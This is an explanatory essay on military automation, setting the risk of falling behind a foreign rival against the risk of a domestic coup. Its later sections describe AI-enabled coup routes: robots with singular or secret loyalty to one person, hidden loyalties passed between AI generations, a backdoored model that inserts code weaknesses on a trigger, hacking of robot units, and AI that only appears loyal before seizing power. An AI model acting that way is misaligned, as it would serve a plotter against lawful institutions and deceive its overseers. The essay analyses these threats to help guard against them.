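# Military AI: weighing the risk of a power grab at home against the risk of falling behind a foreign rival

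## The foreign danger, the domestic danger and the decision

Military AI is software that takes over some of the watching, planning or fighting that soldiers and officers used to do. Governments want it largely because they fear that a rival will have it first. But it also affects a much older problem, which is that the people who hold a country's weapons can turn them on its government, and a president can turn them on the courts and the legislature. A state that automates its armed forces therefore changes two risks. The foreign risk is the likelihood of defeat or coercion by a foreign military and the harm it would do. The domestic risk is the likelihood of a seizure of power by the state's own generals or president and the harm that would do. A seizure of power here means anyone taking control of a state by illegal or illegitimate means.

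Suppose a defence minister in a mid-sized democracy learns that a rival is fielding robot units. Her general staff ask her to replace six infantry brigades with machines within three years. The brigades have about 4,000 soldiers each, or 24,000 in all, and the plan keeps 3,000 of them as operators, mechanics and commanders. The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. If she agrees and the machines work, the rival faces a force that does not tire and whose losses factories can replace. If she refuses and the staff are right about the rival, her infantry may meet machines in battle and lose.

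The plan to cut 21,000 soldiers also affects the domestic risk. A general plotting against the government, or a president determined to stay in office, now has to reckon with 24,000 soldiers who might refuse to take part. Under the plan, he would have to reckon with 3,000, or, if machines do remove the need for human consent, only with the few people who control the machines' orders. The staff are offering her the cut as a military gain, but she cannot approve it without also accepting the greater risk at home.

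Her timetable has a real counterpart. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general and argued that war now changes faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment for it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The next day the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, told his service to give priority to autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, mine-clearing systems and reconnaissance, and to field them no later than fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the new command needs an act of Congress and that the Pentagon hopes to have it in place by October 2027. Hegseth is also asking for roughly $50 billion to increase the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands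 to millions, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026) of the Army's annual conference.

The push is less consistent than those announcements suggest. In January 2026 the Army set up a battalion in Europe to master fighting with drones and ground robots, but it is already phasing out the unit's drone role and returning it to ordinary airborne infantry work. Several military experts criticised the decision in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *New Drone Unit to Be Phased Out*. A minister who follows Washington's example should distinguish the target dates from the units that exist.

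### Two kinds of coup

In a military coup, officers seize power from the lawful government, as Chile's commanders did when they overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting president or head of government seizes power by removing the checks on the office, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in April 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's backing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by military and other elites between 1950 and 2010. It notes that such coups have since become rarer, while worry has grown about heads of state who dismantle the checks from inside.

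The general has troops but no legal claim to power. He needs some units near the capital to move against people whose orders they normally obey, and he needs the rest of the armed forces to stay in barracks. The first group can be small. According to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep other units from intervening. He also has to act quickly and convince his fellow officers that he has already won, because a colonel who expects the coup to fail has good reason to oppose it.

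A president who tries to seize power already has a legal claim to the armed forces' obedience, and they are in the habit of obeying him, so he doesn't need any unit to mutiny. He needs a pretext, often an emergency, and usually has time to prepare one. If a court or the legislature declares his orders unlawful, seizing power becomes harder. To succeed, he then needs the armed forces either to obey him anyway or to decline to protect the institutions he is closing.

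The same safeguard can prevent one kind of coup and help the other. If machines accept only orders authorised by the head of state, a rebellious colonel can do little with them, but a president can do a great deal. If orders also need the general staff's signature, the president loses that freedom, but the general staff gain a veto that plotters among them could use to leave the government undefended. The minister has to ask which of the two coups any arrangement makes harder, and consider the president who appointed her as well as the generals.

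### How an order reaches a soldier

In the United States, an order to use force goes from the president to the secretary of defense, then to a combatant commander (the four-star officer in charge of a region or a type of mission), and down through generals, colonels and captains to the soldiers. Other countries put a prime minister, a cabinet or a chief of staff at different points, but the chain of command is similar. People at every level can refuse. A minister can decline to pass the order on, or resign in public. A general can ask for it in writing and send it to the military lawyers. A colonel can report that his vehicles are not ready. Soldiers can say no, and in many armies the law requires them to refuse a plainly criminal order. They can also fire high or go home. A superior can replace someone who refuses with someone more willing, and near the top this takes little time. Hegseth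 ousted the Army's chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, in April 2026, and George's successor, a former aide to Hegseth, can serve in an acting capacity indefinitely, according to legal experts cited in Hindustan Times. That case involved no coup, and civilian control of an army requires the power to dismiss its generals. But nobody can replace 20,000 infantry soldiers in an afternoon, so refusal at the lowest levels is very hard for a plotter to get around.

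### Three degrees of automation

"Military AI" covers systems that leave this ladder intact and systems that would remove its lower half. Three degrees are worth keeping apart.

The first is advice and target selection. Software proposes a plan or marks a target, and people decide what to do. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, already marks possible targets in imagery and other sensor data for people to check. Everybody who could refuse before can still refuse, but they may be judging from the software's account of the situation. In one scenario, Forethought imagines a coup that exploits this weakness. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few senior officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete.

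The second degree consists of weapons that act under human supervision. The machine may find the target, aim and drive itself, while a person approves the shot or watches with the power to stop it. An autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action, also belongs here if a crew decides when to launch it and supervises its use. Chinese state television has shown four-legged "robot wolves" with micro-missiles and grenade launchers that recognise and aim at targets automatically, while human operators authorise the attack. Its military channel claims that they are in mass production, according to Brasil 247's *China apresenta "matilha robótica" armada com micromísseis em exercício militar urbano*. Because a state broadcaster is describing its own country's weapons, the claim is better evidence of intent than of numbers. Military Times' *How autonomous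 weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg in the United States recently tried out autonomous trucks, drone swarms, robots that clear obstacles and an anti-drone turret that fired only on human authority.

Ukraine has gone furthest in combat, though much of what it does involves less autonomy than the word "robot" suggests. In Operation Vivaldi, which ran from spring 2026 until October, its Third Army Corps sent ground vehicles with machine guns and grenade launchers against Russian positions before small groups of infantry moved up. People steered the vehicles remotely, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*. The military analyst Mick Ryan traces the method to a December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, where dozens of ground vehicles attacked with drones overhead and still needed human operators. *Robotic Ground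 Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes Vivaldi's robots as an addition to infantry and other arms rather than a replacement for them.

Ukrainian commanders want to replace some soldiers with robots. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade intends to substitute ground robots for roughly 30% of its infantry, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has said that up to 30% of infantry could leave the line of contact this year and perhaps 80% in the near future, in remarks repeated in Dagens' *Ukraine reveals new plan to revolutionize the frontline* (2026). These are hopes from officers with a strong interest in the programme. Even if they come true, the robots would remove soldiers from the trenches more than from the decision to fire. One developer described to TechRadar an operator who sits 50 kilometres from the vehicle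 and hands over to a colleague at the end of a shift. That operator can still refuse to fire, but the robots may change how many such people there are and how easily a commander could choose them for their loyalty.

The third degree is units that replace soldiers. Such a force would patrol streets, hold ground, guard buildings and use force without a soldier deciding each time. No army has publicly shown one at the scale of a brigade. The nearest American evidence is an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation running one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some shared drones against opponents under human control. They coordinated well and their reported workload stayed stable, but the study still used 13 people for four main platforms and, as Military Times pointed out, did not demonstrate autonomous manoeuvre by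 a working brigade.

The US Army plans larger trials, including of an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company, a breaching company and an artillery battery, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). Whether each unit belongs to the second degree or the third will depend on how many soldiers remain in it. In December 2026, Chinese state television showed a humanoid robot in a helmet and body armour crawling and training alongside three robot wolves. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) notes in *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* that developers have built prototypes for engineering, chemical defence and reconnaissance, but that it is unknown whether any combat unit has them.

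The domestic danger depends mostly on this third degree. Forethought is most concerned about military AI that is fully autonomous, able to replace human soldiers completely, and widely used across the forces. Its analysis assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, which it judged to be far beyond the systems of April 2025. It also describes some routes to a power grab that need no robots, so turning down the robot brigades would not block them. In one scenario, a head of state with sole access to such AI wins elections by tailored persuasion, watches and prosecutes opponents, invokes emergency powers after a staged cyberattack and finally dissolves the legislature.

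Timing could also count heavily against the three-year plan. Vivaldi required one of Ukraine's best formations, working under heavy electronic jamming, and the formation's commanders doubt that others could easily repeat it. Holding a parliament building against deputies and an unarmed crowd is much easier, because communications are intact and there is no artillery. Machines could therefore become good enough for a coup at home before they are good enough to win a war, and the minister would take on the domestic risk some years before gaining the military benefit. This is an inference from how different the two tasks are, and no public trial has tested it.

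The most likely mistake at this stage is to classify a programme once and never review it. A unit can enter service with one operator for each machine and end up with one for fifty, who only has time to approve targets in batches, yet on paper it is still under human supervision. The minister would see the change if she asked every year, for each unit, how many people must act before it can use force and how many could stop it. The US Army's current orders point towards keeping people involved, since Military Times reported that Telle wants drone and robotics specialists added to all applicable units. Those posts could still be cut once the machines need less help, so they are worth monitoring.

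### The decisions in order

A third danger is AI that acts against all its commanders, including the president. This can overlap with a coup. Forethought raises the possibility that a plotter might rely on machines that only appear loyal to him, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them. This gives the minister another reason to be cautious about units that replace soldiers. The danger can affect a close decision, but it calls for different evidence and remedies, and the minister must still choose between foreign and domestic risk even if engineers solve it completely.

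That choice involves several smaller ones, made in order. The minister first has to estimate how far a slower pace would set her back against the rival, how much automation would raise the chance of a seizure of power, and whether the foreign threat itself makes a coup more or less likely. She can then compare the two risks by stating how much worse she thinks one outcome would be than the other. Next she can choose which forces to automate and who may command them, since a plotter could do far more with infantry brigades than with supply trucks. Buying comes after that, because a contract can give a supplier or a single office the control that the command arrangements were meant to spread. She then needs legislation to fix the limits, including any rules on autonomous weapons like those of the United States, before a crisis gives somebody a reason to waive them. Last, she can negotiate with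 the rival whose robot units prompted the debate. If those talks slow both sides down, she has to revise her first estimate, because waiting would then be less of a disadvantage.

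## Estimating what a slower pace would cost against a foreign rival

The minister's general staff have warned her that her infantry may lose to machines if she waits. To weigh that warning against the danger at home, she needs a rough estimate of how much a slower timetable would raise the chance of defeat. She can get it by combining four others: what the rival has fielded rather than just announced, which missions those systems affect, how much a delay of one or two years would change the result of a war, and how likely a war is while her army is behind.

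The following example combines the four, using invented figures. Suppose that war with the rival has a 2% chance of breaking out in any year, and that a slower timetable would leave her army behind for two years. Suppose also that she would lose such a war 30% of the time with the machines and 40% of the time without them. The chance of war over the two years is about 4%, so the chance of defeat is about 1.2% if she automates quickly (4% × 30%) and 1.6% if she doesn't (4% × 40%). The delay therefore raises her risk of defeat by about 0.4 percentage points. She would add a similar estimate for threats that make her give way without a fight.

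| Assumption | Chance of defeat, fast | Chance of defeat, slow | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army behind for two years, 2% chance of war a year | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| The rival sees the gap, and the yearly chance of war rises to 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
| The gap lasts ten years, 2% chance of war a year | 6.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |

The harm from delay doubles if the annual risk of war is half a percentage point higher, and is five times as large if the gap stays open for ten years. Much of the argument over speed is about whether either would happen.

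### What the rival has fielded

The best public evidence about a rival's military AI concerns China, because the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, has to report to Congress on Chinese forces every year. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) mostly covers 2024. According to the report, Chinese firms are delivering AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but the AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow were either aspirational or modest. Experimental drones that supposedly navigate and coordinate by AI generally needed people to programme fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive other input.

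The PLA has advanced since then. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, found that PLA exercises this year included crewed and uncrewed systems working together, AI that recognises targets and divides fire among weapons, and software that helps commanders make decisions, according to an Arabic summary by the Syrian news agency SANA (2026). China also displayed a drone-swarm system called Atlas and a large aircraft, the Jiutian, that releases and coordinates small drones. An exercise is better evidence of capability than a public display, because a unit must have the equipment and know how to operate it, but it is weaker evidence than combat, because the organisers choose the opponent and can leave out jamming.

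Shortages still hold the PLA back. Chinese researchers complain that they lack varied real-world data to teach drones to recognise what they see, SANA reports. Advanced chips are also scarce. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling them, getting more performance out of weaker ones and buying through shell companies, which is how Huawei obtained about two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the Department of War. Even so, the commission considers the gap in computing power significant and attributes it mainly to US export controls, UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports.

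The gap in language models, the technology behind chatbots, is narrower. Pentagon officials concluded that Chinese models drew closer to the leading American ones during 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). They expect such models to help with code for cyber operations, answers to commanders' questions and tailored propaganda. These uses are serious, but being good at them does not give a rival robotic ground forces. The PLA's intentions are also a poor guide to its present capabilities. It treats AI as increasingly central, and its most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American capabilities by the middle of the century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026).

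### Which missions the machines affect

The minister is deciding about infantry, so she has to ask which of the rival's plans her infantry would have to defeat. The Department of War describes four options Beijing is probably considering against Taiwan: pressure short of war, a campaign of missile and air strikes, a blockade, and an amphibious landing.

AI would help China much more with a missile campaign than with a landing. In a missile campaign, the PLA would probably struggle to assess the damage from its first strikes quickly enough to decide what to hit again, and software that recognises targets could ease that problem. For a landing, China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large invasion force, and the Department of War sees no sign that it is greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. Armed robots would take up some of the limited space on board that soldiers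 need.

Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reports that the commission also believes Beijing is building the means to blockade or quarantine the island without necessarily invading. Robot infantry could do little to break a blockade. If the minister's rival mainly threatens her ports with missiles and submarines, keeping six infantry brigades for two more years would weaken her defence against that threat very little, and the money might do more good in air defence. The delay could weaken her defence a great deal, however, if the rival shares a land border and has trained robot units to attack across it. Her staff should therefore identify the mission at which each delayed unit would fail.

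### What a year or two would change

The most useful combat numbers come from Ukraine, though they concern flying drones more than ground robots. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. She reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that it raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. Much of the gain comes from overcoming jamming, which often cuts the pilot's radio link just before impact.

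Her lower figures broadly fit those of Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Small drones nevertheless accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

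An army without this guidance software may need several times as many drones for the same effect, so delay is a real disadvantage. But a person still picks the target, and the minister can buy the software without dismissing any of the soldiers whose refusal might one day stop a coup. She also cannot infer from hit rates how delaying the replacement of infantry by two years would affect the result of a war. Both armies in Ukraine adopted small drones in huge numbers, and neither won quickly.

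War games can improve the minister's estimate. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, varying assumptions such as American access to bases in Japan. The minister's staff could play their own war plan with six ordinary brigades and then with robot units, keeping everything else the same. They should also play it with the brigades halfway through conversion, when many soldiers have left and the machines are not yet reliable. If war came in the second year of the three-year plan, the fast timetable might leave her army weaker than the slow one.

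### How likely a war is

According to the Department of War, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Washington Times journalist Bill Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅰ)* that the commission found steady progress towards that date despite Xi Jinping's purges of the PLA. Both findings are about readiness, and a government can be ready for a war and never start it. Neither finding gives the minister a probability of war.

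Published forecasts are also hard to use. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed more than 350 strategists and forecasters for *Welcome to 2035* (2025). About 65% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and 40% expected a world war in that time. These figures are shares of respondents, not the probabilities they assigned to each event. An invasion also would not necessarily bring in the United States.

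The difference matters a good deal to the minister's sum. A 20% chance of war over ten years is a little over 2% a year, which is close to her invented figure. A 5% chance is about 0.5% a year and would cut the expected harm from delay by three-quarters. Unless an alliance would draw her country into a war over Taiwan, forecasts about China and the United States are of little use for judging her own rival, and she needs a separate estimate of the chance of war with that rival during the years her army would be behind.

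### The case for speed

Advocates of rapid automation have good reasons to think 0.4 points is far too low. One is the speed of combat. If one side's machines can find a target and fire within seconds, soldiers on the other side who are waiting for approval may be dead before it arrives. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary who promoted AI in the Pentagon, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

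Coordination adds to the advantage. Scharre distinguishes 10,000 drones that each look for a target from 10,000 that work together, attack from several directions at once and repair their own communications network. No human commander could direct so many individually. In remarks quoted in Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, the analyst Arostegui sees an opening for the United States, because forces willing to delegate more decisions may have "a decisive speed advantage" over PLA units that must wait for political and ethical reviews. He says Communist leaders accept this delay partly because they fear disloyal forces.

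Another reason is that autonomous systems let a military add numbers cheaply. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator programme, which was to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The argument is even stronger for a mid-sized democracy with few young recruits to replace its losses.

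A lead may also compound. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once AI can do the work of AI researchers and weapons designers, a lead of only a year or two could become a decisive military advantage. A lead could also grow in a more ordinary way, because an army that fields machines early collects data on how they fail and can use it to improve the next ones. Chinese researchers report a shortage of such data as one of their problems. If this is right, a two-year delay could leave the minister's army behind for ten years.

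A slower pace can do harm even without a war, by weakening deterrence. The Department of War says that it wants to be so strong that "aggression is not even considered". A rival that sees a gap may attack before it closes, or use it to demand territory and trade concessions. This could easily add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of war, which is enough to double the estimated harm from waiting on the figures above.

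### Adoption, error and the arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes the pressure for speed seriously but argues that the competition is not an arms race. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rival states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Spending normally grows about 4–5% a year after inflation, but in arms races it grows more than 10% and sometimes 20–25%. Scharre cites an estimate that American military research on AI received $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the defence budget. He concludes that states are competing to adopt a general-purpose technology, much as they once adopted electricity or the combustion engine.

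His spending figure is now old. Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion for autonomous weapons, which is ten times as much, although it covers procurement and the older figure covered research. The Department of War says China's announced 2024 defence budget rose 5.2% in real terms, which is near Wallace's normal range. China spends more than it announces, but nothing here shows both countries' budgets spiralling upwards together.

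Scharre argues that having a technology first, or even having the best version, usually matters less than working out how to use it. Germany defeated France in 1940 although France and its allies had more tanks, largely because German commanders had found a better way to use theirs. A minister who spends a year trying out two or three robot companies may therefore lose less than a year. This weakens the argument that a lead compounds but doesn't refute it, because AI that designs better AI would have no close parallel in the history of tanks.

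The need for speed also varies by mission. Warships have had automatic modes for air and missile defence since at least the 1980s, because a crew cannot respond in time to several missiles from different directions. Guarding a bridge or holding a town seldom calls for decisions in milliseconds. Scharre thinks it may be several decades before machines fight at that speed along an entire front, though recent progress in AI makes such a long forecast hard to rely on. He also worries that each side's faster machines will push the other to automate more, until leaders on both sides can no longer stop a war from escalating. Nobody can halt a battle the way stock exchanges halt trading when algorithms cause a sudden crash.

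Military systems developed in a hurry may also fail. Schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. AI makes reliability harder to check because engineers have no satisfactory way to test how a system that learned from data will behave when an enemy is trying to confuse it.

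The war with Iran in 2026 may provide a more recent case. A deadly strike on a school in Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in choosing targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control when software recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Their warning is about the process and does not establish that AI selected the school. To attribute the strike to haste, investigators would have to show that software marked or recommended the building, and that people with more time would have noticed the mistake. Until the minister has such findings, the V-22 is better evidence of what haste can do.

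Failures of this sort can reverse her result. She assumed a 30% chance of losing with the machines and a 40% chance without them. If rushed development and poor testing raise the chance of losing with them to 45%, waiting also makes her safer from the rival.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival in this way before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year later American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

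The agencies had very few photographs of Soviet missile bases, so they based their estimates on what Soviet industry could produce if Moscow made missiles a priority. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave higher figures than the Army and the Navy. Then Corona satellites began to photograph Soviet territory, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later accounts put the number of operational Soviet launchers at about four, fewer than America had.

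Analysts made their mistake in the first of the minister's four steps, by treating what the rival could build, and what its leader claimed to be building, as a guide to what it had. Correcting the estimate did not undo all the consequences. Washington went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for actually being behind.

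Governments can underestimate a rival as well as overestimate it. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American officials had spent much of the 1960s underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The minister should therefore be suspicious of a low figure too, especially if her government would find it convenient. Both errors are easier to make about AI than about missiles, because a satellite photograph can show a launcher but not whether a parked vehicle needs a driver, and a rival could change that with a software update.

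Kennedy's campaign also shows why pressure to match a rival may come from voters as well as generals. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this in survey experiments on Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Respondents became significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they learned other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became more willing to use such weapons to protect American troops. Respondents were reacting to short descriptions of weapons that were then largely hypothetical, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. Still, the results suggest that a president or a general staff could win support for automation by publicising the rival's programme, whether or not that programme works. The minister cannot treat public alarm as separate evidence of the threat if her own government's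 announcements caused it.

### Signs of an inflated estimate

An unreliable estimate of the rival's forces is easiest to spot when it counts prototypes, parade vehicles and working units in a single total. The minister can ask her staff to list each system separately, with the date and place where somebody last saw it operate and the number of people running it. Entries that rest only on the rival's state television belong in a separate list.

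Very large spending figures should be treated the same way. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports that President Trump has put China's military spending at more than $4 trillion, about twelve times the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $336 billion for 2025. The Department of War's estimate for 2024 was between $304 billion and $377 billion. A narrower claim in the same CBS News report deserves more attention because analysts can check it against contracts and deliveries. A Washington consultancy calculates that China's spending on military equipment alone overtook the Pentagon's in 2022.

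She should also look for what is missing. The Department of War has good reason to take China seriously, yet its report includes China's shortage of landing ships, poor coordination between services and limited supply of chips. A staff paper that lists no such weaknesses probably describes the rival's plans rather than its army. It is just as revealing if the paper gives a readiness date without a probability of war, or claims that delay would be disastrous without naming a mission. If only the officers who would receive the new equipment produced the estimate, she should commission a second one from analysts whose budgets do not depend on the answer, and ask both teams to explain where they differ.

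Finally, she can ask each team to write down how many robot units the rival will have in a year, how many operators each unit will need and what the units will be able to do. If the units don't appear and the staff's forecast for the following year is just as high, she has good reason to lower that forecast before weighing it against the risk at home.

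## Estimating how automation changes the chance of a seizure of power

The minister's other estimate is harder because nobody has yet used an automated army to seize power. She can start with the obstacles that stop most coups today, ask which of them robot brigades would remove, and adjust historical coup rates accordingly.

### How a coup succeeds

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that an officer's choice depends mainly on who he thinks will win. Hardly anyone wants a battle inside the army, or wants to be on the losing side of one. Commanders are therefore in what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each tries to guess what the others will do.

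In such a game, commanders side with whoever they expect the rest to support. They may therefore all stay loyal, including those who despise the government, or all accept the plotters, including those who would have preferred to resist.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Singh's own, shows how conscience affects an officer's decision to join a coup. Let p be the chance he thinks the coup has of succeeding, c how bad it would be for him to end up on the losing side, and d how much he would mind breaking his oath, measured on the same scale. If he joins, he expects to lose (1 − p)c + d. If he resists, he expects to lose pc. He therefore joins once p is greater than ½ + d/(2c). An officer with no scruples joins as soon as he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. One who minds breaking his oath 60% as much as losing waits until he puts that chance above 80%, and one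 who minds it as much as losing never joins.

Plotters mostly try to influence p. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Coups led by high-ranking officers succeed more often, presumably because people are more likely to believe such a claim from a general than from a sergeant. Singh explained in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that plotters usually announce that they control the military before they do, to create "self-fulfilling expectations". A broadcast does this better than private telephone calls because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh took much of the idea from Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

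A coup can fail even when its leaders seize broadcasters. Turkish soldiers did so in July 2016, and their coup still failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites this case against Singh's emphasis on information. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a video call to a private television channel, and crowds came out to face the soldiers.

### Removing the need to persuade

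Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their Forethought report on coups that machines would let a plotter skip most of this persuasion. They are concerned about AI systems with singular loyalty, which openly obey one person or a small group above the law and institutions. Such a system has no oath to break and no fear of losing, so the plotter doesn't have to convince it.

Soldiers also limit what a plotter can do after he has won. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, which limits how a new ruler can respond to mass protests. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, he mentioned a junta in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. Its soldiers belonged to the same society as the people they were ruling. Machines that followed any instruction would fire on a crowd if ordered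 to, and a general strike would lose much of its force if other machines could keep the economy going.

A plotter may need only a small part of the army. Suppose a tenth of it storms the main buildings, threatens the senior commanders into silence and announces victory. The remaining soldiers may not know how many of the others want to resist, and asking around is dangerous. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, found it hard to accept that a small part could be enough, since two-thirds of an army ought to beat one-third. Davidson agreed that the larger group would win if its members all knew they were on the same side.

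A small share of the military could be even more decisive if its forces were automated. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that it would be enough for 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Setting machines to do nothing in a crisis would leave the loyal 10% unopposed, even though it looks cautious because few people want robots to choose their president. Hesitant soldiers can also change their minds when they hear the president on the radio, while machines with that setting would stay idle until somebody with the right authority changed it.

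The minister's six brigades, with 24,000 soldiers, make up more than 10% of any army smaller than 240,000. But the rest of her army would still be human and could fight back. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said the existing military might retake control if a plotter had only limited drones and robots. He thinks such a coup would probably need some other source of legitimacy, such as a president who pressed the army not to intervene. Partial automation may therefore help a president seize power more than it would help a general.

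### Four routes to an automated coup

The simplest of the four routes that Forethought describes is a flawed command structure, in which the machines obey one person and that person orders a coup. Such a structure can arise without anyone plotting it. Today's weapons don't check whether an order is lawful, and the human who gives the order is responsible for it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this arrangement makes sense while machines do limited tasks but becomes dangerous once they can act alone. Forethought also imagines a rushed purchase in which developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

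Seizing power with a loyal robot army suits a president best, since he can argue that military weapons should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson believes that a robot army loyal to the US president would go against the spirit of the Constitution, but he told the AXRP podcast that he was not confident current law rules it out. A general would benefit instead if he had the final authority to give the robots orders. The robots have to be good enough to replace soldiers, but the plotter doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious.

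An AI has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve someone other than its apparent user and hides this. Secret loyalties are mainly useful to an outsider. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company most likely to try this, although an official, an employee or a foreign government could also try. The company head would tell the company's AI to give the next generation of AI the same hidden loyalty, and each generation would pass it on until one of them designed the software for military robots. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that this more or less requires AI that does most AI research, because human researchers might notice and report it.

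Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a similar but cruder system, which wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when the prompt gave 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that anyone who could try a million different inputs on today's systems would probably discover a hidden agenda. He also told AXRP that controlling an army this way might turn out to be impossible, because the army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment and military contractors would review the designs.

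A president, an officer or a company executive with sole use of the best AI for cyberattacks could try to seize power by hacking the army's robot units, disabling some and taking over others. The attacker's AI would have to be far better at hacking than anything the defenders had, and the army would have to include enough autonomous units to be worth capturing. If one company's AI had designed most of those units in a hurry, they would probably share code and therefore weaknesses.

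A secret build-up does not require robots in the regular army. A president or senior officer could misuse military purchasing to create a personal guard, or an executive could convert civilian robot factories to make weapons. Raising a private army in secret is almost impossible today because it takes many people a long time. This route assumes AI that can design new weapons and run the factories that make them, the most demanding assumption in the Forethought report.

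If the minister accepts the robot brigades, a flawed command structure becomes a danger as soon as robots can do a soldier's work at home. If AI becomes much more capable, so do hacking and secret loyalty. Her later decisions about command and purchasing can reduce all three dangers, so she first needs to know how large they would be without those precautions.

### Algiers, April 1961

In April 1961 four retired French generals tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. On the night of 21 April a Foreign Legion parachute regiment acting for them seized the main government buildings and the radio station in Algiers. Their leader, Maurice Challe, who had recently commanded all French forces in Algeria, tried to win over his former subordinates. Some joined him, others refused, and many waited to see who would win, much as Singh's theory would predict.

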